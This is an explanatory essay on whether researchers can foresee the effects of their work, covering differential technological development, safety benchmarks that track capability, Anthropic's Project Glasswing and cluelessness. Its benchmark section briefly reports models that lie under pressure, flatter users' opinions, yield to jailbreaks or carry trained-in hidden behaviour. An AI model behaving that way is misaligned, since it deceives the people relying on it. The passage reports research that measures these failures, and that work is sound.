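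Even agreement on the number of weeks of acceleration would not have ended the dispute. Christiano gave reasons to think that the method had helped safety research but did not estimate how much, so readers could not compare the benefit with the acceleration. The benefit could also still grow or disappear, depending on whether people can use methods like this to control systems more capable than they are.

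### Three kinds of foresight

A researcher may foresee what type of effect a technology will have, when the effect will arrive, or whether the good effects will outweigh the bad. These are three separate skills, and people who discuss these cases often mix them up by asking whether the researcher "saw it coming".

AI researchers have been best at predicting what kinds of effects AI could have. Wiener described machines pursuing badly chosen goals, Weizenbaum described automated wiretapping, and OpenAI described mass-produced propaganda, all before there was a serious example. But anyone who lists enough possible harms will be right about some of them, and few people remember the false alarms. A fair assessment would count those, as well as the effects that researchers missed. Weizenbaum missed the benefits of speech recognition, and OpenAI missed medical spam.

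Their timing was much worse. Wiener expected automatic factories decades too soon, and OpenAI worried about a model several generations weaker than the ones people later misused. Christiano planned to apply human feedback to language models in the first half of 2018 and to build a first version of a more ambitious system by the end of that year. He later judged both schedules about 2.5 times too optimistic, although they covered only a year or two of his own team's work. Researchers who forecast the timing of their own projects can at least find out when they are wrong and improve their next forecasts.

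None of these cases clearly tests whether researchers can foresee the net value of their work. After sixty years of learning machines and fifty of speech recognition, there is still no agreed estimate of the net value of either. Calculating one would require knowing what the world would have been like without the work, then comparing effects as different as captions for a deaf person and the arrest of a dissident.

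Different decisions require different skills. OpenAI needed to identify only a plausible type of harm to justify a few months' delay and some work on a detector, because those precautions were minor and reversible. To decide how long to wait, it also needed some idea of when people would be able to do serious damage with such a model. A researcher who leaves a field to make the world better, rather than to avoid contributing to harm personally, has to judge whether the work does more good than harm and guess who will take it over.

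## Can researchers reduce risk by choosing which technologies come first?

Differential technological development means influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they protect against. A researcher may know that people would be safer if a technology's safeguards came first, even without knowing whether the technology will do more good than harm. This approach requires less foresight than judging a technology's net value, but more than it first appears to.

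### Where did the idea come from?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that governments could probably not stop a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people could still influence how fast each technology developed. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. For example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to advance quickly and biological weapons to be delayed as long as possible. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) returned to the idea and discussed whether advanced AI should come before or after other risky technologies.

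Bostrom also conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, tests this against the history of bans and finds none that was completely effective. Bans have tended to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, or when few people want it. Governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. Bans have tended to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to copy and in demand. In the 1990s, for example, the United States could not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad.

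In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom dismissed bans too easily. An imperfect ban can still be worthwhile, just as locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen suspects that public opposition stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without any formal ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

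Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into advice for governments, companies and funders. They suggest looking at a whole set of technologies together and asking whether changing their relative timing would reduce a particular risk. They distinguish three kinds of technology that can help:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. From the 1960s, American engineers fitted nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorized use.
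- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing its source. A vaccine protects people from a virus but leaves the virus as it was.
- Substitute technologies provide a similar benefit with less risk, as the replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals did.

The electronic locks also show that a safeguard can be in place and still be ineffective. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks, was slow to adopt them, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

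Sandbrink and colleagues give clean energy as their main precedent. Governments and companies supported solar power for decades while it was too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. According to Sandberg, the price of solar panels falls by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubles. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11 percent of the original (0.8¹⁰). Early support therefore increased sales, which lowered prices and increased sales further.

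This is good evidence that deliberate spending can speed up a substitute. But solar panels produce electricity, which people want to buy, whereas a vaccine against a virus that does not exist yet has almost no customers. Clean energy also came only after fossil fuels had done a great deal of damage.

New forms of encryption are a better example of protection arriving before the threat. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption people use today. Nobody has built one, but mathematicians have designed replacements that should resist it, and the US government published the first standards for them in 2024. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have such a computer, so organizations have to adopt the replacements years before one exists.

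### How much difference does the order make?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and a working protection against it arrives in year 16. If each of the six years between has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all six safely is 0.99⁶, so the total risk is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 percent.

| What researchers speed up | Danger arrives | Protection in use | Unprotected years | Total risk |
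|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 16 | 6 | 5.9% |
| Protection by two years | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Both by two years | Year 8 | Year 14 | 6 | 5.9% |
| Protection by one year, danger by two | Year 8 | Year 15 | 7 | 6.8% |

The risk depends only on the gap between the two dates, so delaying the danger by two years would help as much as speeding up the protection by two years. In the last row, researchers make progress on protection but still leave everyone less safe.

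Few researchers can speed up anything by two years, but getting the protection even one month sooner lowers the total risk by about 0.08 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, that reduction would save nearly 80,000 lives on average, provided nobody else would have made the same progress anyway.

To use this reasoning, a researcher has to know which technology would arrive first. If the protection was going to be ready in year 9, before the dangerous technology, speeding it up achieves nothing. Forecasters are bad at predicting dates, and the gap between two dates can be even harder to predict than either one. Suppose the dangerous technology is forecast for year 10 and the protection for year 16, each with a typical error of five years, and the errors are unrelated. The typical error in the gap is then about seven years (√(5² + 5²)), and the protection has roughly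 a one in five chance of coming first even if nobody speeds it up. The gap is easier to predict if the same things, such as cheaper computers, would speed up or delay both technologies.

Researchers also have to know how much their work speeds up each technology, because advancing a protective technology does no good if the same work brings the dangerous one forward by the same amount.

Finally, people have to use the protection. If researchers finish it two years sooner but users still don't adopt it until year 16, the risk stays at 5.9 percent. A protection that works only half the time still leaves a risk of 0.5 percent a year, so having it two years sooner lowers the total risk over the first 36 years by about 0.9 percentage points instead of 2.

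### Can anyone sort technologies in advance?

Nielsen doubts that people can reliably say which technologies are protective. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which looked defensive, would make the United States more likely to strike first because it would have less to fear from Soviet retaliation. Missiles that can survive an attack and hit back are meant to deter anyone from starting a nuclear war, even though they look offensive. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call devices that connect brains to computers "obviously" defensive because they could help people keep up with advanced AI, while others say they are obviously offensive because a company or government could use them to control people.

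Bostrom's own list supports Nielsen's point. In 2002 he recommended early development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He acknowledged its dangers but thought it could help people manage the risks of nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom). He also recommended surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default. Nielsen suspects few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether people's answers simply depend on which danger worries them at the time. But he has gradually come to think it at least plausible that superintelligence will be essential for protection.

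Sandberg agrees that such judgments often go wrong. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop a stealth bomber. But Sandberg thinks some judgments are much easier. Anyone can see the danger of making a virus more contagious, because the danger is the point of the change. Problems are also easier to anticipate when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects.

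Nielsen's objection is therefore strongest against broad categories such as "AI" or "brain-computer interfaces", whose effects depend on who uses them and how, and weaker against narrow projects with a direct effect. He accepts flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety as clear cases. He recommends that independent people with different backgrounds regularly reassess whether a line of work is still protective. Tanglao (2024), in *Michael Nielsen*, quotes a later essay in which Nielsen still recommends working on the idea.

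### What if protection also helps attackers?

Some protective work helps attackers directly. An army that has vaccinated its own soldiers can release a disease with less risk to itself, and a program that finds flaws in software is as useful to a thief as to the software's owner. In the illustration, this kind of work changes both dates.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the best-known case for defensive technologies in *My techno-optimism* (2023). *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes his proposal, called "d/acc", as a variation on Bostrom's. Buterin argued for technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as better ventilation, early disease detection, secure software and tools that help people check what they read. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and whose government leaves much power to local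 communities. In his view, people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful central authority.

Buterin's approach works well against misuse when a technology clearly helps one side more than the other. An air filter in a school is almost useless to an attacker and slows the spread of almost any airborne disease, so a researcher who works on air filters doesn't need to predict which disease will come or when. The approach gives less guidance when attackers and defenders want the same tool, as they do with much of AI. Buterin also suggested that brain-computer interfaces could help people keep up with superintelligent AI, although people disagree about how to classify these interfaces.

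### Can competition cancel the gain?

A company that feels safer may take more risks. If researchers speed up the protection by two years and companies respond by releasing the dangerous technology one year sooner, the gap between the two shrinks only from six years to five, and the risk falls only to 4.9 percent. If companies release it three years sooner, the gap grows to seven years and the protective work has increased the risk.

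In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that work on AI safety can create false confidence. They replied that this was mainly a problem for the future, because many companies did not yet have a safety research team. That reply is weaker now that the leading AI companies have such teams and compete intensely. The objection applies less to protections that work whatever the companies do, such as a hospital's air filters, which are just as effective if a developer releases a model early.

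Sandberg expects speeding up protective technologies to meet less resistance than slowing down dangerous ones, because researchers welcome new funding and fight cuts. But he thinks the approach will fail when people believe that any gain for others is a loss for them. Two countries in an arms race may treat each other's defenses as threats, as the Soviet Union did with Reagan's proposed missile defense system.

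### Who decides what counts as safe?

Whoever chooses which technologies to speed up gains power over everyone else. Nielsen points out that this approach relies on more technology to solve the problems technology creates, and so shifts power toward the people who develop it. A government could also call a technology protective because it helps the government watch its critics.

Buterin would rather have many people make these choices than one authority. Sandberg adds that having many independent actors helps when a step is good, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because only one of them has to recognize its value. If ten funders each have an independent 10 percent chance of recognizing the value of a protective project, the chance that at least one will fund it is 65 percent.

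However, the ordinary curse still applies if one of the ten funders mistakes a dangerous project for a protective one. Leaving the choice to many funders therefore works best for projects like air filters, where a mistake wastes money but does little other harm. Sandbrink and colleagues see their approach as a way to generate options, which people should then judge on other grounds too. They do not offer it as a substitute for wider oversight of technology.

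### Does AI safety research also make AI more powerful?

The same AI research often reduces some risks and increases others. Training on human feedback was meant to make AI safer but also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, and researchers still disagree about which effect was larger. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term capability externality for the extent to which safety work also makes AI more powerful. They point out that a more intelligent system may avoid accidents but can also do more damage, so the overall effect of its intelligence on safety is uncertain.

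They ask safety researchers to measure how much a method improves both a specific safety metric and general abilities, such as accuracy at recognizing images or scores in video games. A method should improve the balance between the two, and cautious researchers should look for methods that barely affect general abilities.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, or noticing when an input is unlike anything the system saw in training. A self-driving car could use it to slow down for something strange. More accurate image-recognition models usually detect anomalies better without any special effort. They showed that some methods improved detection more than expected from a model's accuracy, so researchers could make progress on safety without simply building a better model.

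Some safety researchers say they need to advance AI's abilities in order to study the problems of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many other people are already doing this, so safety researchers can wait for the results and meanwhile work on problems that few others are studying. They also reject the argument that the most responsible company should try to stay ahead of its competitors. They doubt that any company could reliably keep a large lead, and think the money this would take might do more good if spent on safety research.

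Their rule is a useful check, but a project with a good balance may reduce risk only a little. Suppose one project brings the protection a year closer and the danger six months closer, while another brings the protection one month closer and does not affect the danger. The second has the better balance, but the first shortens the gap between danger and protection by six months instead of one. Researchers who followed the cautious version of the rule would choose the second, which is the wrong project. In practice nobody can convert test scores into months. That is a good reason for caution, but it also means that researchers cannot tell how much safety they are giving up.

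The rule also covers only the externalities visible at the time. When Christiano and his colleagues introduced their version of human feedback in 2017, they tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. A researcher following the rule then would have measured the method's effect on those tasks and learned almost nothing about what it would do for a chatbot five years later.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

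To measure progress on safety, researchers need tests that do not simply reward more capable models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether common safety tests meet this condition. The title is the paper's term for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

The researchers first gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between the models. This single "capabilities score" accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which runs from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the exact reverse of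 the other.

The table gives some of their results. A higher score means safer behavior on every test.

| Safety test | What a model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognize everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Give answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
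| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resist tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Researchers therefore learned little from the first four safety tests that they could not have learned from an ordinary ability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of about half of the safety tests they studied, and that verbal arguments were a poor way to predict which ones. QuALITY was relevant to safety because researchers had used it in experiments on how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do.

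The negative results are more worrying because more capable models did worse on those tests. Researchers therefore cannot expect general progress to solve the problem. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will remain or get worse as models improve.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. The Brier score depends on both whether a model is right and whether it is appropriately confident, so comparing models by their Brier scores mostly shows which is more accurate. On one large test, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, while that of a measure of calibration alone was only 0.20.

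Ren and colleagues measured whether more capable models get better safety scores, while Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether safety work makes models more capable. The correlations therefore do not measure capability externalities, though people could easily read them that way. For example, a researcher might find a way to stop a model from repeating misconceptions without making it more capable, even though scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions, have a correlation of 0.81 with capability. Ren and colleagues recognize that researchers can avoid this confusion by comparing methods on the same model, but say that people have often ignored such conventions.

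A low correlation does not make a test good, since a test that gave models random scores would also have a correlation of about zero. Ren and colleagues called a correlation low if it was below 0.4, but with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. Many of the models were also closely related, which makes the figures even less certain. The study also left out areas without well-established tests, such as finding hidden behavior that somebody has trained into a model.

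Ren and colleagues followed their own advice in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from knowledge. They first established what a model believed, then pressured it to say something else. They found that larger models knew more but were not more honest.

### Does it help to give defenders a head start?

In April 2026 Anthropic began a large practical test of putting protection first. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them, so it withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. In June it added about 150 more, and predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to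 12 months.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners used the defenders' head start to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first few weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version.

Fixing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was much slower. By May 22, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. It was still early, since maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. But some had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

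By November, critics were calling the program a disappointment. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 reported findings and only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared these figures with Anthropic's own and found the criticism partly unfair. Most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, because people had to check them first. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had released fixes for 629, or about 12 percent. The 217 included only findings marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list. Many of the reports were also probably recent, because Anthropic had added more than 4,600 entries to that list since September.

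Even so, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known fix, and the earliest date in Anthropic's forecast for rival models was only a month away. Some of the reports were also wrong. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities.

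Outsiders cannot judge the whole program from these figures, because they don't include what companies such as Microsoft fixed in their own software. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, found that attackers had used only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean most of the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders fixed them first.

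It is also unclear whether Anthropic widened or narrowed the gap between danger and protection, because it developed the dangerous ability itself. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, although they missed the most sophisticated ones and were less effective at exploiting flaws. Attackers need to exploit flaws, but defenders mostly need to find them, so an advance mainly in exploitation would be more useful for attack than for defense. In that case, defenders would have benefited mainly from having the ability first.

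That exclusive access was brief. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. From then on, the defenders' advantage depended largely on how well those safeguards worked.

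The program was still probably better for defenders than releasing the first model to everyone in April. Companies that could repair their own code used the time well, and attackers could not use a flaw that Mozilla fixed in the spring against an updated browser in the autumn. For open-source software, however, checking and repairing flaws was the slowest step, and finding more of them did little to speed it up. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities. Experts still saw repair as the main obstacle after Anthropic reorganized defenders' access that month (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

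KIberblick runs a much smaller search for flaws and checks each one before reporting it. It says developers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. KIberblick is describing its own service, and the flaws it reported may have been easier to fix. But its result fits the other evidence that a researcher who wanted to protect open-source software in late 2026 could do more by helping maintainers check reports and write fixes than by building a better way to find flaws.

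## How should a researcher choose when the long-run effect could be good or bad?

A researcher who helps volunteers repair open-source software can see within months whether the repairs worked, but most research choices have less clear results. Someone deciding whether to publish a new way of training AI may have good reasons to expect both benefit and harm, and may not learn for decades which is greater. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness, which means having no adequate grounds for saying whether an act's total long-run effects are good or bad.

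### Why might everyone be clueless?

James Lenman made the best-known argument in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), which attacks consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Some acts, such as killing someone or having a child, change which people exist later. The effects of such acts spread through every following generation in ways nobody can trace, and a great many trivial acts lead to acts of this kind. The foreseeable consequences are therefore only "a drop in the ocean", as MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) put it.

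In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and one couple conceives a different child as a result. The difference between what that child does in a lifetime and what the other child would have done is much larger than the benefit of one safe crossing.

Some philosophers have replied that an act's effects fade with time. Greaves finds this implausible because the number of people whose existence depends on the delay grows with each generation. We also can't rely on the good and bad effects to cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total after 10,000 effects will typically be about 100 units from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping the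 old lady will turn out better than walking past.

But she doesn't think this should affect the decision. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. The actual distant effects will almost certainly not cancel, but a reasonable person gives both stories the same probability. The stories therefore cancel when that person calculates the expected value, and the decision depends on the old lady's safety.

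This reply relies on the principle that possibilities are equally probable when there is no reason to favor any of them, and that principle can lead to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single color could give red a probability of one half, by treating the possibilities as red and not red, or one tenth, by treating them as ten different colors. Greaves accepts that the principle fails as a general rule, but she argues that some restricted version must still be right, because people rely on one when they bet on a coin or interpret a medical trial.

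### Which kind of ignorance do researchers have?

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple". In "complex" cases, there are specific reasons to think each option will have better long-run effects than the other, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Her main example is giving money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can cancel them out by giving both sides equal weight.

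Most difficult research choices are complex, with known reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects. Work on human feedback could help people control advanced AI but could also speed up its arrival, and Christiano and Habryka could not agree on the balance even with years of evidence. The same project also has countless simple effects that the researcher can ignore, such as delaying somebody's train while travelling to a conference. For a few projects, such as better air filters, nearly all the known reasons favor one side.

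The idea that effects fade applies better to research than to road crossings. If a rival would have published the same result six months later, the futures with and without the earlier publication may soon have much the same technology, even though different people live in them. That limits how much is at stake in an ordinary result, but a researcher still cannot tell from this whether publishing six months earlier did good or harm. The argument also fails when an early result causes something irreversible.

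*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Greaves points out that choosing a degree, taking a job or deciding whether to have children is also complex in her sense, yet few people are paralyzed by it. She suspects either that paralysis is an overreaction in charitable decisions too, or that her account misses what makes charitable decisions feel different. In any case, cluelessness gives researchers no reason to stop working, because stopping also has unknown long-run effects.

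### What if nobody can put a number on it?

One response is to pick the most reasonable probability and act on it. Many philosophers think a single number is arbitrary when the evidence is this poor, and prefer to use every probability the evidence allows. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses invented numbers to show how this can affect a choice between two charities. A donation for bed nets does 10 units of good for one child, and a donation to grant a sick child's wish does 1 unit. Future generations lose 100 units if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't.

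Suppose the chance of running out is 30 percent after the wish donation and anywhere from 30 to 80 percent after the bed-net donation, because nobody knows what a larger population would do. The wish donation is then worth 1 − 30 + 35 = 6 units, and the bed nets are worth anything from −60 to 15. Neither donation is better at every probability in the range, although the bed nets help a child ten times as much.

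Greaves considers several rules for such cases. A lenient rule allows any option unless another is better at every probability, so it would allow both donations. A strict rule forbids an option if another is better at any of the probabilities, so it would forbid both. She prefers to say that it is indeterminate which option is allowed. That may accurately describe the discomfort of the choice, but it gives no guidance on which option to choose.

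Kollin and colleagues propose "bracketing", setting aside the people for whom one is clueless about which option is better and deciding based on everyone else. In the example, the donor sets aside future generations and chooses the bed nets, 10 units to 1. A researcher who brackets might judge a medical AI model by the patients it will help in the next few years and ignore its unclear influence on the pace of AI progress in general. Bracketing would not excuse ignoring a likely misuse, since that effect is clearly bad.

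The method has serious problems. It can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, so someone who follows it might pay for a series of swaps and end up where they started. Kollin and colleagues offer a version for sequences of choices that avoids this, but they concede that it may not recommend gathering information even when that seems necessary. A reader of the EA Forum post on *Bracketing Cluelessness* similarly worried that people could set aside the value of learning more along with the effects they are unsure about. This is a bad flaw for researchers, because learning more is often their best option.

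The result can also depend on how people group the effects. Suppose a medical model gives patients better diagnoses next year and later changes their working lives in ways nobody can predict. Someone who groups the effects by patient may have to set aside both, but someone who groups them by year can still count the better diagnoses.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favors work with near-term benefits. Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in 2021 that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one at which reducing risks from AI saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified because, although preventing human extinction would clearly be good, a given attempt to prevent it may not make it less likely. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that serious attempts to shape the distant future are especially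 prone to backfire. Cutting a nuclear arsenal, for instance, might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

Friederich's argument is strongest against projects that need a long chain of events to go as planned, and much weaker against protective work that is also useful soon, such as repairing software. But near-term benefits alone are not a safe guide, since a harmful technology can also be useful at first.

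### What can a researcher be blamed for?

People who can't know how their work will turn out can still be careful or careless about it. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas bases her account of scientists' responsibility on this difference. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), she argues that scientists are responsible for what they intend and for some side effects. A person who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, and one who should have realized they were creating it but didn't is negligent. For example, someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer is negligent if they don't think about how to control the fire, and reckless if they see the danger and light it anyway.

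Courts often decide what people should have realized by asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Douglas thinks this is easier to judge for scientists, because they constantly discuss the implications of their work with each other. By this standard, the 1986 paper on backpropagation was blameless, since no reasonable colleague could have foreseen today's chatbots. But a company that released an image generator in 2026 without considering fake pictures of real people would be negligent.

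The opposing view is that scientists produce knowledge and society is responsible for how it is used. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that science needs complete freedom and that "artificial limitations of tools or subject matter are unthinkable". University of Waterloo's *When should innovation take an ethical pause* (2014) quotes Douglas on scientists who still say, "I just develop the technology." Bridgman's view has some appeal because scientists have no special authority to decide what society should do with a discovery. But most AI researchers seem to reject it, at least for people who create AI systems.

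Douglas replies that people do not value knowledge above everything else. If they did, they would let scientists test chemicals on children. She also thinks nobody else could weigh the consequences of research for scientists. A defense lawyer can keep a client's past crimes secret because the legal system gives police and prosecutors the task of uncovering them. Science has no equivalent, and many risky choices come up in the middle of a project, where outsiders don't see them. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who was working on the bomb, calculated that it could not, and hardly anyone outside the project could have asked the question.

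If scientists refused this responsibility, outsiders would need the power to intervene at every stage, and scientists would lose the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect. The argument is strongest while the research is under way, because once an AI model is finished, outsiders can test it and may find dangers its developers missed. Douglas accepts that more reflection may slow science down, and compares this to a careful driver who takes longer to arrive. *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (Douglas, 2021) reports that recent statements of scientists' duties tie responsibility to freedom, whereas most earlier ones set the two against each other.

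One weakness of judging scientists by what their colleagues would have foreseen is that a whole field can miss the same danger, as the biologists who recommended work on mirror bacteria in 2019 did. Whether they were negligent depends on whether a reasonable group would have invited an immunologist.

The philosopher John Forge goes further than Douglas. In a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, 2013), he compares a scientist to a railway guard. Unlike a passenger, a guard who fails to notice an open door before the train leaves has done something wrong, because checking the doors is part of the job. Forge thinks scientists have a similar duty to look ahead, because everyone now knows that science affects people. He says they must avoid research that causes harm, and he encourages them to do research that prevents it.

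Douglas weighs a project's harms against all its benefits, including the value of knowledge, and expects the vast majority of research to continue. Forge gives knowledge no special weight and holds that only benefits that prevent harm can justify a risky project. Under his rule, a faster video generator with a real risk of serious misuse would be hard to defend however many people enjoyed it, while a cancer test with the same risk might be acceptable.

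A duty to look ahead makes sense only if scientists can do so. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, argued that scientific findings and their uses are unpredictable. According to *The Responsible Scientist*, Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir's review of Forge's 2008 book, Forge answers that applicants for patents and grants routinely describe future uses. He concedes that nobody can foresee inventions that combine several lines of research, as deep learning did. The reviewers object that he treats scientists as isolated individuals and neglects competition, secrecy and pressure from employers. A junior employee who knows of a danger may have no power to delay a release.

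Neither account tells a researcher what to do when duties conflict. *The collective responsibilities of science* (Politi, 2024) notes that scientists have duties to both knowledge and society, with no guidance on which should come first. But both accounts judge researchers by what they could have known and how they acted on it, so whether researchers are to blame doesn't depend on whether their work turns out to cause harm.

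### When is it worth waiting?

When nobody knows whether a result will do good or harm, the obvious precaution is to delay publishing it. Suppose a result has a 55 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 45 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. Publishing now does 55 − 45 = 10 units of good on average. The researcher could instead wait for a signal of whether the result will do good or harm, such as the outcome of a limited release, and publish only if the signal is favorable. Waiting loses 5 units through delayed benefits and extra work.

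If the signal is right 70 percent of the time, the researcher publishes a good result in 0.55 × 0.7 = 38.5 percent of cases and a harmful one in 0.45 × 0.3 = 13.5 percent. That is worth 38.5 − 13.5 − 5 = 20 units, twice as much as publishing now. If the signal is right with probability q, the general formula is:

value of waiting = 55q − 45(1 − q) − 5 = 100q − 50

If the signal is right 60 percent of the time, waiting is worth 10 units, the same as publishing now. If the signal is right only 55 percent of the time, waiting is worth 5. At that accuracy, an unfavorable signal only brings the odds back to even, so it gives the researcher no reason to prefer withholding the result. The researcher loses 5 units by waiting and gains nothing from the signal.

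Waiting can also help when people disagree about the starting odds. The table gives each option's value, in units, for three probabilities of a good result.

| Option | 40% chance of good | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | −20 | 10 | 20 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a signal that is right 55% of the time | −10 | 5 | 10 |
| Wait for a signal that is right 70% of the time | 5 | 20 | 25 |

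A researcher who knows only that the chance of a good outcome is between 40 and 60 percent may not be able to tell whether to publish. But at every probability in that range, waiting for the better signal beats both publishing now and deciding not to publish, so the researcher can choose to wait without a more precise estimate.

Delay is worth its cost only when it brings information that could change the decision. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had some chance of doing this because people were using the smaller versions while the company watched. A researcher can also ask a specialist in another field to look for dangers, or pay people to try to misuse a system before its release. (Delay can also give others time to prepare defenses, a benefit the example leaves out.)

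Most signals that arrive within a year or two are about early uses and misuses. A researcher who relies on them to predict whether the result will have done more good than harm after thirty years is unlikely to be right even 60 percent of the time.

### What rules survive weak foresight?

A rule can be worth following even if nobody can predict its effect in a particular case. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown replies to Lenman that people often have good statistical reasons to think a pattern of action tends to produce better results. If researchers in a field make 100 independent choices, each with the 55 percent chance of doing good used above, good outcomes will outnumber bad ones about 82 percent of the time. This reasoning holds only if the small advantage is real and no single harm is large enough to outweigh everything else.

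**Researchers should prefer steps that someone can reverse.** Collingridge advised favoring choices that are easy to correct, and the same advice applies to publication. Thomas Douglas, an Oxford philosopher who also contributed to Rappert and Selgelid's book, points out that there are usually more than two options. A scientist might publish only part of a result, or share it with a restricted group. Such steps leave time to act on a signal when it comes. But they delay benefits, make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, and leave more power with whoever controls access. They also achieve little if a rival is about to publish everything, and a step may stop being reversible once customers depend on it.

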